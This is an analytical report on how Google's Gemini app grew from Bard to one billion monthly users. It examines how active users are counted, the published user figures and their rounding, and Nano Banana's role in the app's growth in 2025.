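# The Gemini app's growth to one billion monthly users

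## From Bard to Gemini: the product being counted

On 11 August 2026 Google announced that more than one billion people use the Gemini app each month. The app is Google's AI assistant for the general public. A person types a request, speaks it or adds a picture, and the app replies with text, speech or an image. It works on phones, on computers and in a web browser. Google's blog post announcing the figure, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), also described the app as the fastest-growing product in the company's history.

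Both statements depend on what Google is counting, and since when. Those details need some explanation because the app had a different name for almost eleven months, reached Android phones and iPhones at different times, and shares the name "Gemini" with the AI models it uses.

### Bard

Google built the product in a hurry. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 to enormous public interest. Google's researchers had pioneered the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, but the company had kept its chatbot experiments mostly out of public view because the technology was unpredictable, according to *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025). In December 2022 Google gave Sissie Hsiao a hundred days to build a chatbot. Hsiao had joined the company in 2006 and worked on Search, Docs and advertising before taking over the voice assistant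 Google Assistant in 2021 (9to5Google, 2025).

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). He called it an experimental service and opened it first to selected testers, with a public release planned within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a language model Google had unveiled two years earlier. This version needed much less computing power, so Google could offer Bard to more people.

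Two days later, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in a short promotional clip, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. Asked for discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that would interest a nine-year-old, Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. The error was probably not the only reason for the drop. Google had also held an event that morning without explaining how or when Bard would come to Search, and a day earlier Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's functions built in.

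Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023 through a waitlist for people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) described it as "an early experiment", said that Google had limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, and included an example in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Pichai warned staff in a memo the same day that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023). Fortune (2023) attributed the caution to the risk that a faulty chatbot could hurt Google's advertising business, which depended on a search engine that billions of people used to reach the internet.

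Bard's release went without major problems, but a few weeks later Verdict reported that it had received neither the praise nor the attention that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had. In informal, uncontrolled comparisons, users mostly preferred ChatGPT to Bard, according to The Decoder. Pichai did not dispute that Bard was behind. He told *The New York Times* that Google had put "a souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars, and that it had deliberately started with a light model. Google replaced that model with a stronger one, PaLM 2, in May 2023, and brought Bard to the European Union in July.

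### The Gemini models and the new name

The word "Gemini" arrived on 6 December 2023, and it did not yet refer to an app. It was the name of a family of AI models. A model is the trained system that produces the answers; an app is the product through which a person reaches it. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, described three sizes: Ultra for the most complex tasks, Pro for a wide range of work, and Nano, which was small enough to run on a phone. (Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.)

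Google put the new models in several products, including Bard, which began using a specially tuned version of Pro that day. Nano went into the Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarized voice recordings. Google was also testing Gemini in Search, and outside developers could build software on Pro from 13 December.

Bard kept its name through all this. In *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, Hsiao (2023) promised a more capable version, Bard Advanced, for early 2024. She also wrote that people who rated answers in blind tests now preferred Bard to the leading free alternatives. That would be a big improvement since the spring, but she didn't name the alternatives or say how many people rated the answers.

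On 8 February 2024 Google renamed Bard to Gemini and released the planned Bard Advanced as Gemini Advanced, at $19.99 a month. Hsiao (2024) explained in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Bard existed to give people direct access to Google's models, so it would now carry the name of the best ones. By then the free chatbot was available in more than 230 countries and territories and in over 40 languages.

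Gemini was a new name for an existing service. According to AARP's *In the AI Arms Race, Google Bard Morphs Into Gemini*, the web address changed from bard.google.com to gemini.google.com, and people could keep using the chatbot there as before. Albergotti reported that in April 2025, more than a year after the change, Google still called the group behind Gemini the "Bard team".

On 8 February Google released a separate Gemini app for Android. Until then people had used Bard in a web browser. The app launched in English in the United States, with other countries, Japanese and Korean to follow from the next week. Anyone who downloaded it, or switched over from within Google Assistant, could open Gemini in the ways that had previously opened Assistant, such as saying "Hey Google" or, on some phones, pressing the power button.

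iPhone owners waited longer for an app of their own. Google's plan in February 2024 was to add Gemini to the existing Google app on iPhones over the following weeks, behind a switch at the top of the screen. The separate iPhone app came out worldwide on 14 November 2024, as Marquardt (2024) announced in *The Gemini app is now available on iPhone*. Google had already tried it quietly in a few regions, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini app to US iPhone users* (2024). The main gain for users was Gemini Live, a spoken conversation that a person can interrupt, which the version inside the Google app lacked. On 27 November Google (2024) opened the mobile app on both kinds of phone to people with work accounts, and began extending it to schools and universities.

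News reports of the billion mark have confused these dates. Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* says that Bard was renamed Gemini in December 2023 and that the standalone app followed in November 2024. Google's own posts contradict both dates. Google launched the Gemini models in December 2023 and renamed Bard two months later. The app that launched in November 2024 was the iPhone version, which came nine months after the Android one. The public could first use the product on 21 March 2023, and counting from a later date makes the growth to one billion users look faster.

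Sissie Hsiao ran the chatbot for its first two years. In early 2024 it caused a second embarrassment when its image generator put women and people of color into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. On 2 April 2025 Google told staff that Hsiao was stepping down immediately and would return in another role after a short break. Josh Woodward, the head of Google Labs, which turns the company's models into experimental products, replaced her. A spokesperson confirmed the change, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025), and said Woodward would keep his Labs job.

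Woodward's best-known product at that point was NotebookLM, which can turn a user's documents into something like a podcast. Albergotti read the appointment as a sign that Google now cared as much about the products around its models as about the models. Woodward was still in charge in July 2026, a month before the billion-user announcement. That month he asked people on X what Gemini still could not do well, and more than 1,700 replied, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026).

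### The app, the models and Search

Far more people use Gemini models than use the Gemini app. When Hassabis wrote in December 2023 of "bringing Gemini to billions of people through Google products", he meant the models, and no app of that name existed yet. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above Google's search results has used Google's AI, perhaps without noticing, but has not opened the Gemini app.

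Google has kept its chatbot and its search engine separate from the beginning. Pichai's February 2023 post covered Bard in one section and upcoming AI features for Search in another. A month later, Hsiao and Collins called Bard "complementary" to Search, and Bard included a button that opened ordinary search results in a new tab. The Search features have since grown into two large products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are the summaries above the results. AI Mode lets people ask Search a question and then follow up, much as they would with a chatbot.

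Google reports a separate number of users for each. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, his speech at the company's developer conference that May, gave these:

| Name | What it is | Monthly active users, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app | An AI assistant with its own apps and website | More than 900 million |
| AI Overviews | AI-written summaries above the results in Google Search | More than 2.5 billion |
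| AI Mode | A conversational way of using Google Search | More than 1 billion |
| Gemini models | The AI models behind the Gemini app and many other Google products | No figure |

Adding these figures together would give a misleading total because anyone who uses both AI Overviews and the Gemini app appears in two rows. Google has not said how large the overlap is.

The division may not last in this form. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, argued that AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search are becoming one product. If so, the two middle rows will get harder to tell apart. The Gemini app is outside that merger, at least for now. Google's news site has a *Gemini App* section (Google, 2026), separate from those for Gemini models and Search.

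### Monthly, weekly and daily users

Pichai mentioned the milestone again when Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says that the app "had reached 1 billion users", omitting the word "monthly", which greatly changes the meaning of the figure.

An active user is someone who used a product at least once in a given period. The period is a month for monthly active users, a week for weekly active users, and a day for daily active users. Each user counts once per period, however often they use the product.

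Suppose ten people have an app on their phones in June 2026. Two open it every day. Three open it only on Sundays. Four open it only once, on Wednesday 3 June. The last person never opens it.

The app has nine monthly active users in June, since everyone but the last person opened it at least once. From Monday 22 to Sunday 28 June, it has five weekly active users, because the two daily users and the three Sunday users opened it. On Wednesday 24 June, it has two daily active users.

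Nine, five and two are all correct user counts for the same ten people. The weekly and daily counts also depend on which week or day is chosen. The weekly count is nine in the first week of June, when the four tried the app, and the daily count is five on any Sunday. The daily count averages about 2.5 over the month. Dividing that by the nine monthly users gives a daily-to-monthly ratio of about 28 percent, a rough measure of how far the app has become a habit. If all nine had opened it every day, the ratio would be 100 percent and the monthly count would still be nine.

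A monthly count is therefore the largest of the three, and it counts a person who tried the app once the same as one who relies on it every day. Rivals are also hard to compare when they count users over different periods. OpenAI's reported target for ChatGPT was one billion *weekly* users by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo, while Google's milestone is one billion monthly users. In the invented example, one company could advertise nine users and another five for the same app.

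## The published user figures, from 90 million to one billion

Gemini's monthly user figures first became public in April 2025, two years after Bard's release, when Google showed a slide at a US antitrust hearing. The slide listed 90 million monthly users for October 2024 and 350 million for March 2025. From May 2025, Google announced the figures itself, mostly at its developer conference, I/O, or with Alphabet's quarterly results.

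### Bard and early 2024

Google appears to have published no user count for Bard, or for Gemini before October 2024. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, reported 49.7 million "visitors" to Bard in April 2023, Bard's first full month, and 142.6 million in May. These figures are almost certainly visits rather than people, because the firm's traffic totals counted the same person again on each return, and it did not yet have a count of separate people for May.

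The same data allow a rough estimate of how many people made Bard's 142.6 million visits. ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, who made 1.76 billion visits, or about 8.5 each. At that rate, Bard's visits would have come from about 17 million people. Bard's users may well have come back less often, in which case there were more of them.

Embryo's *Statistics about Google Bard* gives a much larger number, 30 million monthly active users in March 2023, and credits it to the website MLYearning. That figure is hard to believe. Bard opened on 21 March through a waitlist in two countries, so 30 million people would have had to get in and use it within eleven days, yet it had fewer than 50 million visits in all of April.

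Similarweb provides a better estimate for February 2024, when the chatbot's name changed. It estimated 51.7 million unique visitors, a new high. This figure counts people, but it probably leaves out those who used the new Android app because it covers only web traffic. Growth from 52 million in February to 90 million in October would average about 5 million users a month, far slower than any later growth. But comparing an outside estimate with an internal count is unreliable, so the series starts in October 2024.

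### The court slide

The hearing was part of the US Justice Department's case accusing Google of illegally monopolizing search. Google had lost the year before, and the court was now deciding on remedies. The department wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to AI, so it suited Google to show that its chatbot was behind. Schoon, in *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*, said The Information first reported the slide and agreed that Google was "currently the underdog". Google estimated that ChatGPT had roughly 600 million monthly users in March 2025, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing* (2025).

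The figures give no evidence that Google switched to a more generous way of counting when it began announcing them itself. It had a reason to switch, since a low count was useful in court and a high one is useful with investors. But a switch should have produced a jump between the last court figure, 350 million in March 2025, and the first public one, 400 million in May. There was no obvious jump, and growth was slower than over the winter. A real slowdown could still have masked a change of method.

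Slashdot's summary also mistakenly describes the 350 million monthly users as "up from 9 million daily users in October 2024", which suggests a 39-fold increase. The monthly figure for October was 90 million, so monthly users had grown 3.9-fold.

### Google's announcements

Google announced 400 million monthly users at I/O in May 2025, and Pichai repeated the figure there a year later. The next figure was 450 million, released with Alphabet's second-quarter results in July 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users*.

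In October 2025 Pichai (2025) gave a figure of "over 650 million monthly active users". PYMNTS changed users to downloads in its headline, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*. A download count includes everyone who ever installed an app, even if they opened it only once, and leaves out people who only use the website.

Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call* that the app had over 750 million monthly users by February 2026. In late April, Pichai (2026) gave no monthly figure for the app in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. He said that Google's consumer AI subscriptions had had their strongest quarter ever, mainly because of the Gemini app, and he ended by inviting listeners to I/O on 19 May. At I/O he announced that the app had passed 900 million, so Google may have been saving the number for the bigger audience.

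On 22 July, Pichai (2026) reported 950 million monthly users in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, this time without "over" or "more than". Google announced one billion 20 days later.

| Date | Monthly users | Wording | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 90 million | "90 million monthly" (press report of the slide) | Slide in the US search antitrust case, April 2025 |
| March 2025 | 350 million | "350 million monthly users worldwide" (press report of the slide) | The same slide |
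| 20 May 2025 | 400 million | "400 million monthly active users" (as repeated in 2026) | Google I/O |
| 23 July 2025 | 450 million | "450 million monthly active users" (press report) | Second-quarter results |
| 29 October 2025 | 650 million | "over 650 million monthly active users" | Third-quarter results |
| 4 February 2026 | 750 million | "over 750 million monthly active users" | Fourth-quarter results |
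| Late April 2026 | None | None | First-quarter results |
| 19 May 2026 | 900 million | "we've surpassed 900 million" | Google I/O |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | "950 million monthly active users" | Second-quarter results |
| 11 August 2026 | 1 billion | "surpassed 1 billion monthly users" | Google's blog |
| 28 October 2026 | 1 billion | "has reached one billion users"; "1B+" | Third-quarter results |

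On the day of the milestone, Pichai also posted on X that "1B+ people" were using the app every month, quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users*.

### Net additions per month

The gaps between these figures range from 20 days to five months, so the increases are converted below to net additions per month to make them comparable. Net additions are the number of people who started using the app minus the number who stopped.

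From 23 July to 29 October 2025, for example, the count rose from 450 million to 650 million, or 200 million in 98 days. An average month has 30.4 days, so 98 days is 3.22 months, and the count grew by about 62 million a month. The last column gives the steady monthly percentage growth rate that would turn the first figure into the second.

| Interval | Change in monthly users | Days | Net additions per month | Growth per month |
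| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 90 to 350 million (+260) | 151 | 52 million | 31% |
| March to 20 May 2025 | 350 to 400 million (+50) | 50 | 30 million | 8% |
| 20 May to 23 July 2025 | 400 to 450 million (+50) | 64 | 24 million | 6% |
| 23 July to 29 October 2025 | 450 to 650 million (+200) | 98 | 62 million | 12% |
| 29 October 2025 to 4 February 2026 | 650 to 750 million (+100) | 98 | 31 million | 5% |
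| 4 February to 19 May 2026 | 750 to 900 million (+150) | 104 | 44 million | 5% |
| 19 May to 22 July 2026 | 900 to 950 million (+50) | 64 | 24 million | 3% |
| 22 July to 11 August 2026 | 950 million to 1 billion (+50) | 20 | 76 million, if kept up for a month | 8% |

The court figures give a month but no day, so the table dates them to the last day of the month, the earliest that a count for the whole month could be complete. This matters little for the first row, but if the second row's 350 million dates from the middle of March, the app added 23 million users a month between then and I/O, not 30 million.

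The app gained 910 million monthly users over the full 649 days, an average of about 43 million a month. Growth was clearly faster during two long stretches. The first, from October 2024 to March 2025, included the launch of the iPhone app. The second, from July to October 2025, included the release of Nano Banana, Google's popular image model.

The app added more users per month in the second stretch, 62 million against 52 million, but its percentage growth was higher in the first, at 31 percent a month against 12 percent. The percentages differ because the app was already five times as large when the second stretch began. In October 2024, 52 million new users a month was more than half the existing total, while in July 2025, 62 million was about a seventh of it. At 31 percent a month, the number of users doubles in about two and a half months; at 12 percent, it takes about six.

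Had the first growth rate continued, Gemini would have reached a billion users before the end of July 2025, but it took a year longer. A falling percentage is normal for a growing product, since the same number of new users is a smaller share of a larger total, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether interest in Gemini was fading. Absolute growth was more uneven. Gemini added users slowly in spring 2025, very quickly in late summer and autumn, and then at a rate of 24 million to 44 million a month until July 2026.

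SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) puts I/O 2026, and with it the 900 million figure, in June, but the event was on 19 May. With a mid-June date, the next 50 million users would appear to have arrived in about five weeks instead of nine, and growth early that summer would look nearly twice as fast as it was.

### Fifty million users in 20 days

By the published figures, Gemini grew fastest just before it reached one billion monthly users. It went from 950 million to one billion in 20 days, a rate of 76 million a month, after two months at a third of that rate. The figures are probably too coarse to measure growth over 20 days, though it may really have tripled.

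Most of the published figures are minimums, so "over 750 million" could mean 751 million or 790 million. Every figure Google has announced since May 2025 is a multiple of 50 million, which suggests that Google waits for the count to pass a multiple before reporting it. If so, the true count on 22 July 2026 was anywhere from 950 million to just under a billion, even though Pichai left out the "over" that day.

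The Gemini app could have reached one billion users by 11 August 2026 without growing any faster than before. It gained 200 million users in the 168 days between February and July, or about 36 million a month. At that pace it would add 24 million in 20 days, so it would have needed 976 million users on 22 July. If it had more than that, slower growth would have been enough.

The announcement dates can also make the time between milestones look shorter than it was. Alphabet reports results on a schedule, so the user count may have passed a round number weeks before the company announced it. Google did not tie the billion-user announcement to results or a conference, so it probably made that announcement soon after the count reached one billion.

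It is also unclear which month each figure covers. When Pichai reported 950 million in July, he also gave a user figure for the Ask YouTube feature, which he explicitly said was for June. If the Gemini figure was also for June, and the billion was for July, the app added the 50 million users over a month rather than 20 days. Google may instead count the 30 days up to each announcement, in which case the two periods overlap by ten days and many people's visits went into both counts.

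The same problems affect longer intervals, though less. If Google rounded every figure down to the nearest 50 million, the app gained between 150 million and 250 million users from July to October 2025, or 47 million to 78 million a month. For February to May 2026 the range is 29 million to 58 million a month. Because the ranges overlap, the app could have grown faster in early 2026 than in autumn 2025, after Nano Banana's release, but only if rounding overstated the 2025 increase and understated the 2026 one. For May to July 2026 the range runs from almost nothing to 48 million a month, so the apparent slowdown that summer and the burst that followed may both be artifacts of the published figures.

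Combining the last two intervals gives a steadier growth rate. The app grew from 900 million monthly users on 19 May to one billion on 11 August. That is 36 million a month over 84 days, the same pace as in the months before.

### After the milestone

Google's August announcement was less exact than its earlier figures. It gave only a lower bound of one billion monthly users, as EconoTimes pointed out in *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). Google repeated that figure in *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) without giving a higher one.

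According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet said in its third-quarter earnings release on 28 October 2026 that the app "has reached one billion users", and the accompanying slides listed "1B+" monthly active users. The release, like Xinhua's report, omitted the word "monthly".

In the eleven weeks after the milestone, growth of 36 million a month would have added more than 90 million users, bringing the total to almost 1.1 billion. Google could have announced 1.05 billion, since it had reported an increase of 50 million in July. Either growth slowed after August, or Google wanted people to remember the one billion figure.

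The October figure allows a comparison over full years, where rounding and odd dates matter much less. Rijo calculated that Gemini gained about 350 million monthly users between October 2025 and October 2026, a rise of 54 percent. In the previous twelve months it had grown from 90 million to 650 million, a gain of 560 million, or more than 600 percent. Matching that gain in the second year would have brought Gemini to 1.21 billion users by October 2026, which Google would probably not have written as "1B+".

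## Launches from 2024 to Nano Banana in autumn 2025

Google released new features for the Gemini app during both periods of fast user growth, October 2024 to March 2025 and July to October 2025, but also in the slower months between them. Almost any rise in users would have come shortly after a launch, so the timing is very weak evidence that the launches caused the growth.

A launch is more likely to have caused a rise in users if it came before the rise and early enough for people to try it before Google's next count, if Google credited it with bringing in users, and if outside data, such as download estimates, rose at the same time.

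Google's explanation of the app's growth matters because only Google can see what new users do when they first open it. But Google would probably rather credit a clever feature than, say, a deal to put the app on phones. Outside firms don't have that motive, but their estimates are rough and incomplete. A firm that tracks app stores misses people who use Gemini in a web browser or whose phones came with the app.

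Even when a launch meets all three conditions, other causes may have contributed to the growth that followed. Suppose an app adds 20 million users in an ordinary month and 50 million in the month after it gets a new feature. About 20 million of those 50 million would probably have come anyway. If a phone maker also began shipping phones with the app that month, some of the other 30 million may have come from those phones. No one can observe how many users the app would have added without the feature. The best ways to estimate that number are to look at the app's earlier growth and a rival's growth over the same weeks.

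### From 90 million to 450 million users

Google launched Gemini Live, the app's voice conversation feature, in August 2024 alongside its Pixel 9 phone. It later added languages and countries, according to Google's *Gemini Live*. The launch came two months before the count of 90 million users, so that count included some of the people Live attracted. Live conversations last five times as long as typed ones on average, according to Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*. This suggests that people who use Live like it, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

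The launch of the iPhone app in November 2024 fits the timing of the winter's growth better, but too few people used the app to explain that growth. Gemini gained 260 million users between October and March. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025), which ranks AI products for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz using estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, reports that nearly 90 percent of Gemini's mobile users were on Android. Even if all 450 million Gemini users in July 2025 had used the mobile app, only about 50 million would have been on iPhones.

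Google announced Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, the first of a new generation of models, on 11 December 2024. It could take live input beyond text and generate images, according to OraCore's *Gemini 1.5 Pro-002, Flash-002 and 2.0 Flash update Google AI*. The same month, paying subscribers got Deep Research, a tool that plans an investigation, searches for material and writes a report. Free users got it only in March 2025, in more than 45 languages, as 9to5Google reported. They therefore had it for a few weeks at most before Google counted 350 million users, so it can't explain much of the winter's rise.

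The app-store charts show no link between these launches and the rise either. Gemini's best position on Apple's US chart before Nano Banana was third, on 28 January 2025, according to figures Notebookcheck took from Appfigures, which estimates app downloads. That was seven weeks after Google announced Gemini 2.0 and eight weeks before it released Gemini 2.5. It was also shortly before web traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, peaked in February. General curiosity about chatbots may have helped Gemini that week as much as Google's launches did.

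Most of the winter's new users probably never downloaded the app. *India leads the way on Google's Nano Banana* (Singh, 2025) gives Appfigures estimates of 15.2 million downloads in India from January to August 2025, about 16.6 percent of the world total, which implies about 92 million downloads worldwide over those eight months. At its average pace that winter, Gemini gained more than 150 million monthly users from January to March alone. If the estimates are roughly right, the other new users used the website, already had Gemini on their phones, or switched from Google Assistant. A new feature can draw people to a website, but it less obviously explains why someone whose phone came with the app started using it.

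Google did credit Gemini 2.5 with growth in the app's use. It released an experimental version of 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and free users could try it by early April, according to Android Sage's *First 2025 Gemini App Update Features 2.5 Pro & Audio Overview* (2025). The model took first place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. At I/O in May, Pichai reported "strong growth and engagement particularly with the 2.5 series of models" and said usage had risen 45 percent among people using 2.5 Pro in the app (*Google I/O 2025*, 2025).

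Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the last week of March, at the end of the period of fast growth, and growth then slowed, so the timing doesn't fit the idea that the model sped up growth. The 45 percent figure measures how much people used the model, so people who already had the app could account for all of it. Growth might have slowed even more without 2.5 Pro, but there is no way to check.

At I/O on 20 May, Google made camera and screen sharing in Gemini Live free for everyone. A person could point a phone at a broken appliance and talk through the repair. Android Authority's *Gemini Live camera and screen sharing kicks into high gear* (2025) reported that Google had started with paying subscribers in March, then announced the feature for all Android users, and was now adding iPhones. Google also made the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash the app's default model.

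Veo 3, announced the same day, generates short videos with sound, including dialogue, from a written description. At launch, the Gemini app offered it only to US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, which cost $249.99 a month. The clips may have advertised Gemini, but most people who saw one and opened the app in the first weeks could not make their own. In July, Pichai called Veo 3 a "viral hit" and said that people had made over 70 million videos with it since May, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Transcript* (2025). In August, Google let free users try it for a weekend, according to *Gemini app updates 2.5 Flash with better response formatting, image understanding*.

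Outside data showed an increase after Veo 3 launched for Google Labs, but not for the Gemini app. Moore and Zhao found that traffic to the Labs website rose more than 13 percent, its largest one-month climb in a year. The site hosts Flow, a separate filmmaking tool that also uses Veo 3.

User growth slowed further between I/O and late July. Pichai said in July that daily requests had grown more than 50 percent from the first quarter, while monthly users had grown 29 percent since March. Each person may have been making more requests, but growth in users could also explain the whole increase, because the app had fewer than 350 million users for most of the first quarter.

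None of these launches meets all three conditions. The winter's growth is harder to explain, because it was much faster and Google has not publicly tied it to any feature.

### What Nano Banana did differently

Google released Nano Banana, officially named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on 26 August 2025. The nickname began as a code name for LMArena, where companies can test unfinished models anonymously. According to *How Nano Banana got its name* (Marini, 2026), product manager Naina Raisinghani had to supply a code name at 2:30 in the morning and combined two of her own nicknames.

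People began trying Nano Banana on LMArena in early August, and for a few weeks they could only guess who had made it. They discussed its edits and silly name on social media, so people knew about it before it reached the Gemini app.

Google had already added an image editor to the app in late April, as Thurrott's *Google Gemini Gets a Major Image Editing Upgrade, and It's Bananas* noted, but that launch had no visible effect on the user figures. Nano Banana's main improvement was keeping people recognizable. An image generator redraws a face when it edits a photo, and small errors are obvious to anyone who knows the person. Sharon and Brichtova (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, that a picture of a friend that is "close but not quite the same" doesn't feel right.

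To use Nano Banana, a person uploads a photo and describes the change in ordinary words. Google's suggestions included a 1960s beehive haircut and a tutu for a chihuahua. The model makes the change while keeping the person or pet otherwise looking the same. It can also combine photos, for instance by putting a man and his dog, photographed separately, on the same basketball court.

Edits can build on one another. Someone can start with a picture of an empty room, ask for painted walls, then add a bookshelf and a coffee table, and the model is meant to leave the rest of the image unchanged at each step. This takes no skill with photo software. Tom's Guide's *Gemini is now #1 in the App Store* (2025) said people did not need to be experts at writing prompts either.

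These abilities suited social media, since a picture of oneself in another decade is worth posting only if friends can tell who it is. Raisinghani also credited the way Google released the model. Unlike Veo 3, it reached consumers and developers in every country on the same day.

Few of the new users seem to have paid. According to Singh, Appfigures estimated that users in India spent $13,000 in the app between 1 and 16 September, while downloads there peaked at 414,000 in one day.

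### From Thailand to India

In the most popular trend, people uploaded a photo of themselves and asked for an image of themselves as a figurine, often standing in front of a computer screen. Woodward, the app's head, said that it started with an influencer in Thailand and "suddenly it jumped to Vietnam and Indonesia", according to Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*. David Sharon, who leads image and video generation for the app, told Singh that the trend spread from Thailand to Indonesia and then to India, where it gained enough momentum to become global.

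Early image counts fit that account. On 8 September, Manila Bulletin's *Filipinos lead the charge in Google Gemini's new AI photo editing wave* (2025) reported that people in the Philippines had made 25.5 million images, more than in any other country. Indonesia followed with 19.2 million and Thailand with 18.4 million. The three countries' total of about 63 million would be almost a third of the 200 million edits Google had reported worldwide four days earlier, if the counts cover roughly the same period.

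India overtook them within days. On 11 September Woodward wrote that "India has found" the editor, and he later said Google would need "temporary limits" on use to cope with demand, according to *Here's why usage of Gemini's Nano Banana image editor is growing*. On 12 September Google (2025) called India one of the top countries for the feature, and by 17 September Sharon was calling it the leading one. Daily downloads in India rose from 55,000 on 1 September to the peak of 414,000 on 13 September.

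Besides copying the figurine, Indian users made portraits in the style of 1990s Bollywood films, vintage pictures of themselves in sarees, and pictures of themselves in front of Big Ben. Google's India team published a list of such ideas, some with the exact text to type. These trends were easy to pass on because anyone who liked a picture could use the same text with their own photo.

Google's *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia* later reported that Gemini's active users in the region had more than doubled in a year. This is weak evidence that the Nano Banana craze had a lasting effect there, because Gemini's worldwide user count also more than doubled between July 2025 and July 2026.

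### New users, rankings and downloads

Woodward said that by 4 September, nine days after the launch, more than 10 million people using Nano Banana were new to the Gemini app (9to5Google, 2025). By 9 September, he said, the app had gained 23 million new users, according to 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app*. MSPowerUser's *Gemini just knocked ChatGPT off the App Store* also attributes to him a figure of 13 million new users in four days, which matches the difference between the two counts. That is more than three million new users a day, about three times the rate of the first nine days.

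| Date in 2025 | Google's counts since launch | Gemini's app-store position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 September | Over 10 million new users; over 200 million images | No. 2 productivity app on iPhone; No. 13 free app on Google Play |
| 8 to 9 September | 23 million new users; over 500 million images | No. 2 iPhone app in the US |
| 12 September | No new count | No. 1 free iPhone app in the US; No. 2 in Canada and the UK |
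| 15 September | No new count | No. 1 iPhone app in the US, Canada, the UK and Germany; No. 2 on Google Play in the US |

All Global News' *Gemini tops the App Store thanks to new AI image model* attributes the 500 million images to new users alone, or about 22 per user. Google's count covered everyone who used the editor, including existing Gemini users.

On Google Play in the United States, Gemini rose from 26th place on 8 September to second, behind ChatGPT, a week later. The Decoder's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT for the first time* (2025) reported that Gemini also took first place from ChatGPT on iPhones in several countries. These rankings are good evidence of a sudden change, but its size is hard to judge from them because charts compare apps with one another over a short period, and only about a tenth of Gemini's mobile users had iPhones.

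Perez (2025), in *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*, used Appfigures data to report 12.6 million downloads of the Gemini app in the first half of September, compared with 8.7 million in all of August. Downloads per day had roughly tripled. Perez's figure of a 45 percent increase compares half a month with a whole one.

Downloads then sped up again. Appfigures' *The AI Race Rages On! The Most Downloaded Apps in September* (2025) put the total for September at 40 million, mostly from Google Play, so more than 27 million came in the second half of the month. Another seven million followed in the first few days of October. Most downloads therefore came after Woodward's last count of new users.

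Gemini's downloads more than quadrupled in September, and Nano Banana is by far the most likely explanation. If people had become more interested in chatbots generally that month, or if students had been looking for help at the start of the school year, ChatGPT's downloads should have risen too. Instead, they fell slightly from August, to 45 million.

### How much of the 200 million it explains

The 23 million new users that Google reported account for 11.5 percent of the rise from 450 million to 650 million, assuming they were all still using the app in late October. There is no published explanation for the other 177 million.

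But Nano Banana's share was almost certainly higher than 11.5 percent, because Woodward's count covered only two weeks. Google appears to have published no later count, but downloads allow a rough estimate. There were probably at least 32 million more downloads between 9 September and the end of the month. If each brought one new user, Gemini had gained about 55 million users by the end of September.

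The true number may have been higher, because many new users didn't download the app. Downloads in August and the first half of September totaled 21.3 million, fewer than the 23 million new users Google counted in just two weeks. During those two weeks, Gemini seems to have gained about 2.5 new users for every download. If that ratio held for the rest of September, the total reached about 100 million.

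By this estimate, a quarter to a half of the 200 million had started using Gemini by the end of September, and October's newcomers would add to that. The estimate is crude because the ratio may have fallen as the craze went on, and some people surely made a figurine and never came back. It also counts people who would have tried Gemini that month anyway.

Gemini would have kept growing without Nano Banana. It had been adding 24 million to 30 million users a month since March. At that pace, it would have gained about 75 million to 100 million between the July and October figures, reaching roughly 525 million to 550 million by late October. Pichai had reportedly set a goal of 500 million by the end of 2025 (9to5Google, 2025), so Gemini would have met it early even at the slower pace.

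That leaves 100 million to 125 million users above the earlier trend. Nano Banana could plausibly account for most of them, though it was available for only the last 64 of the 98 days between the two figures.

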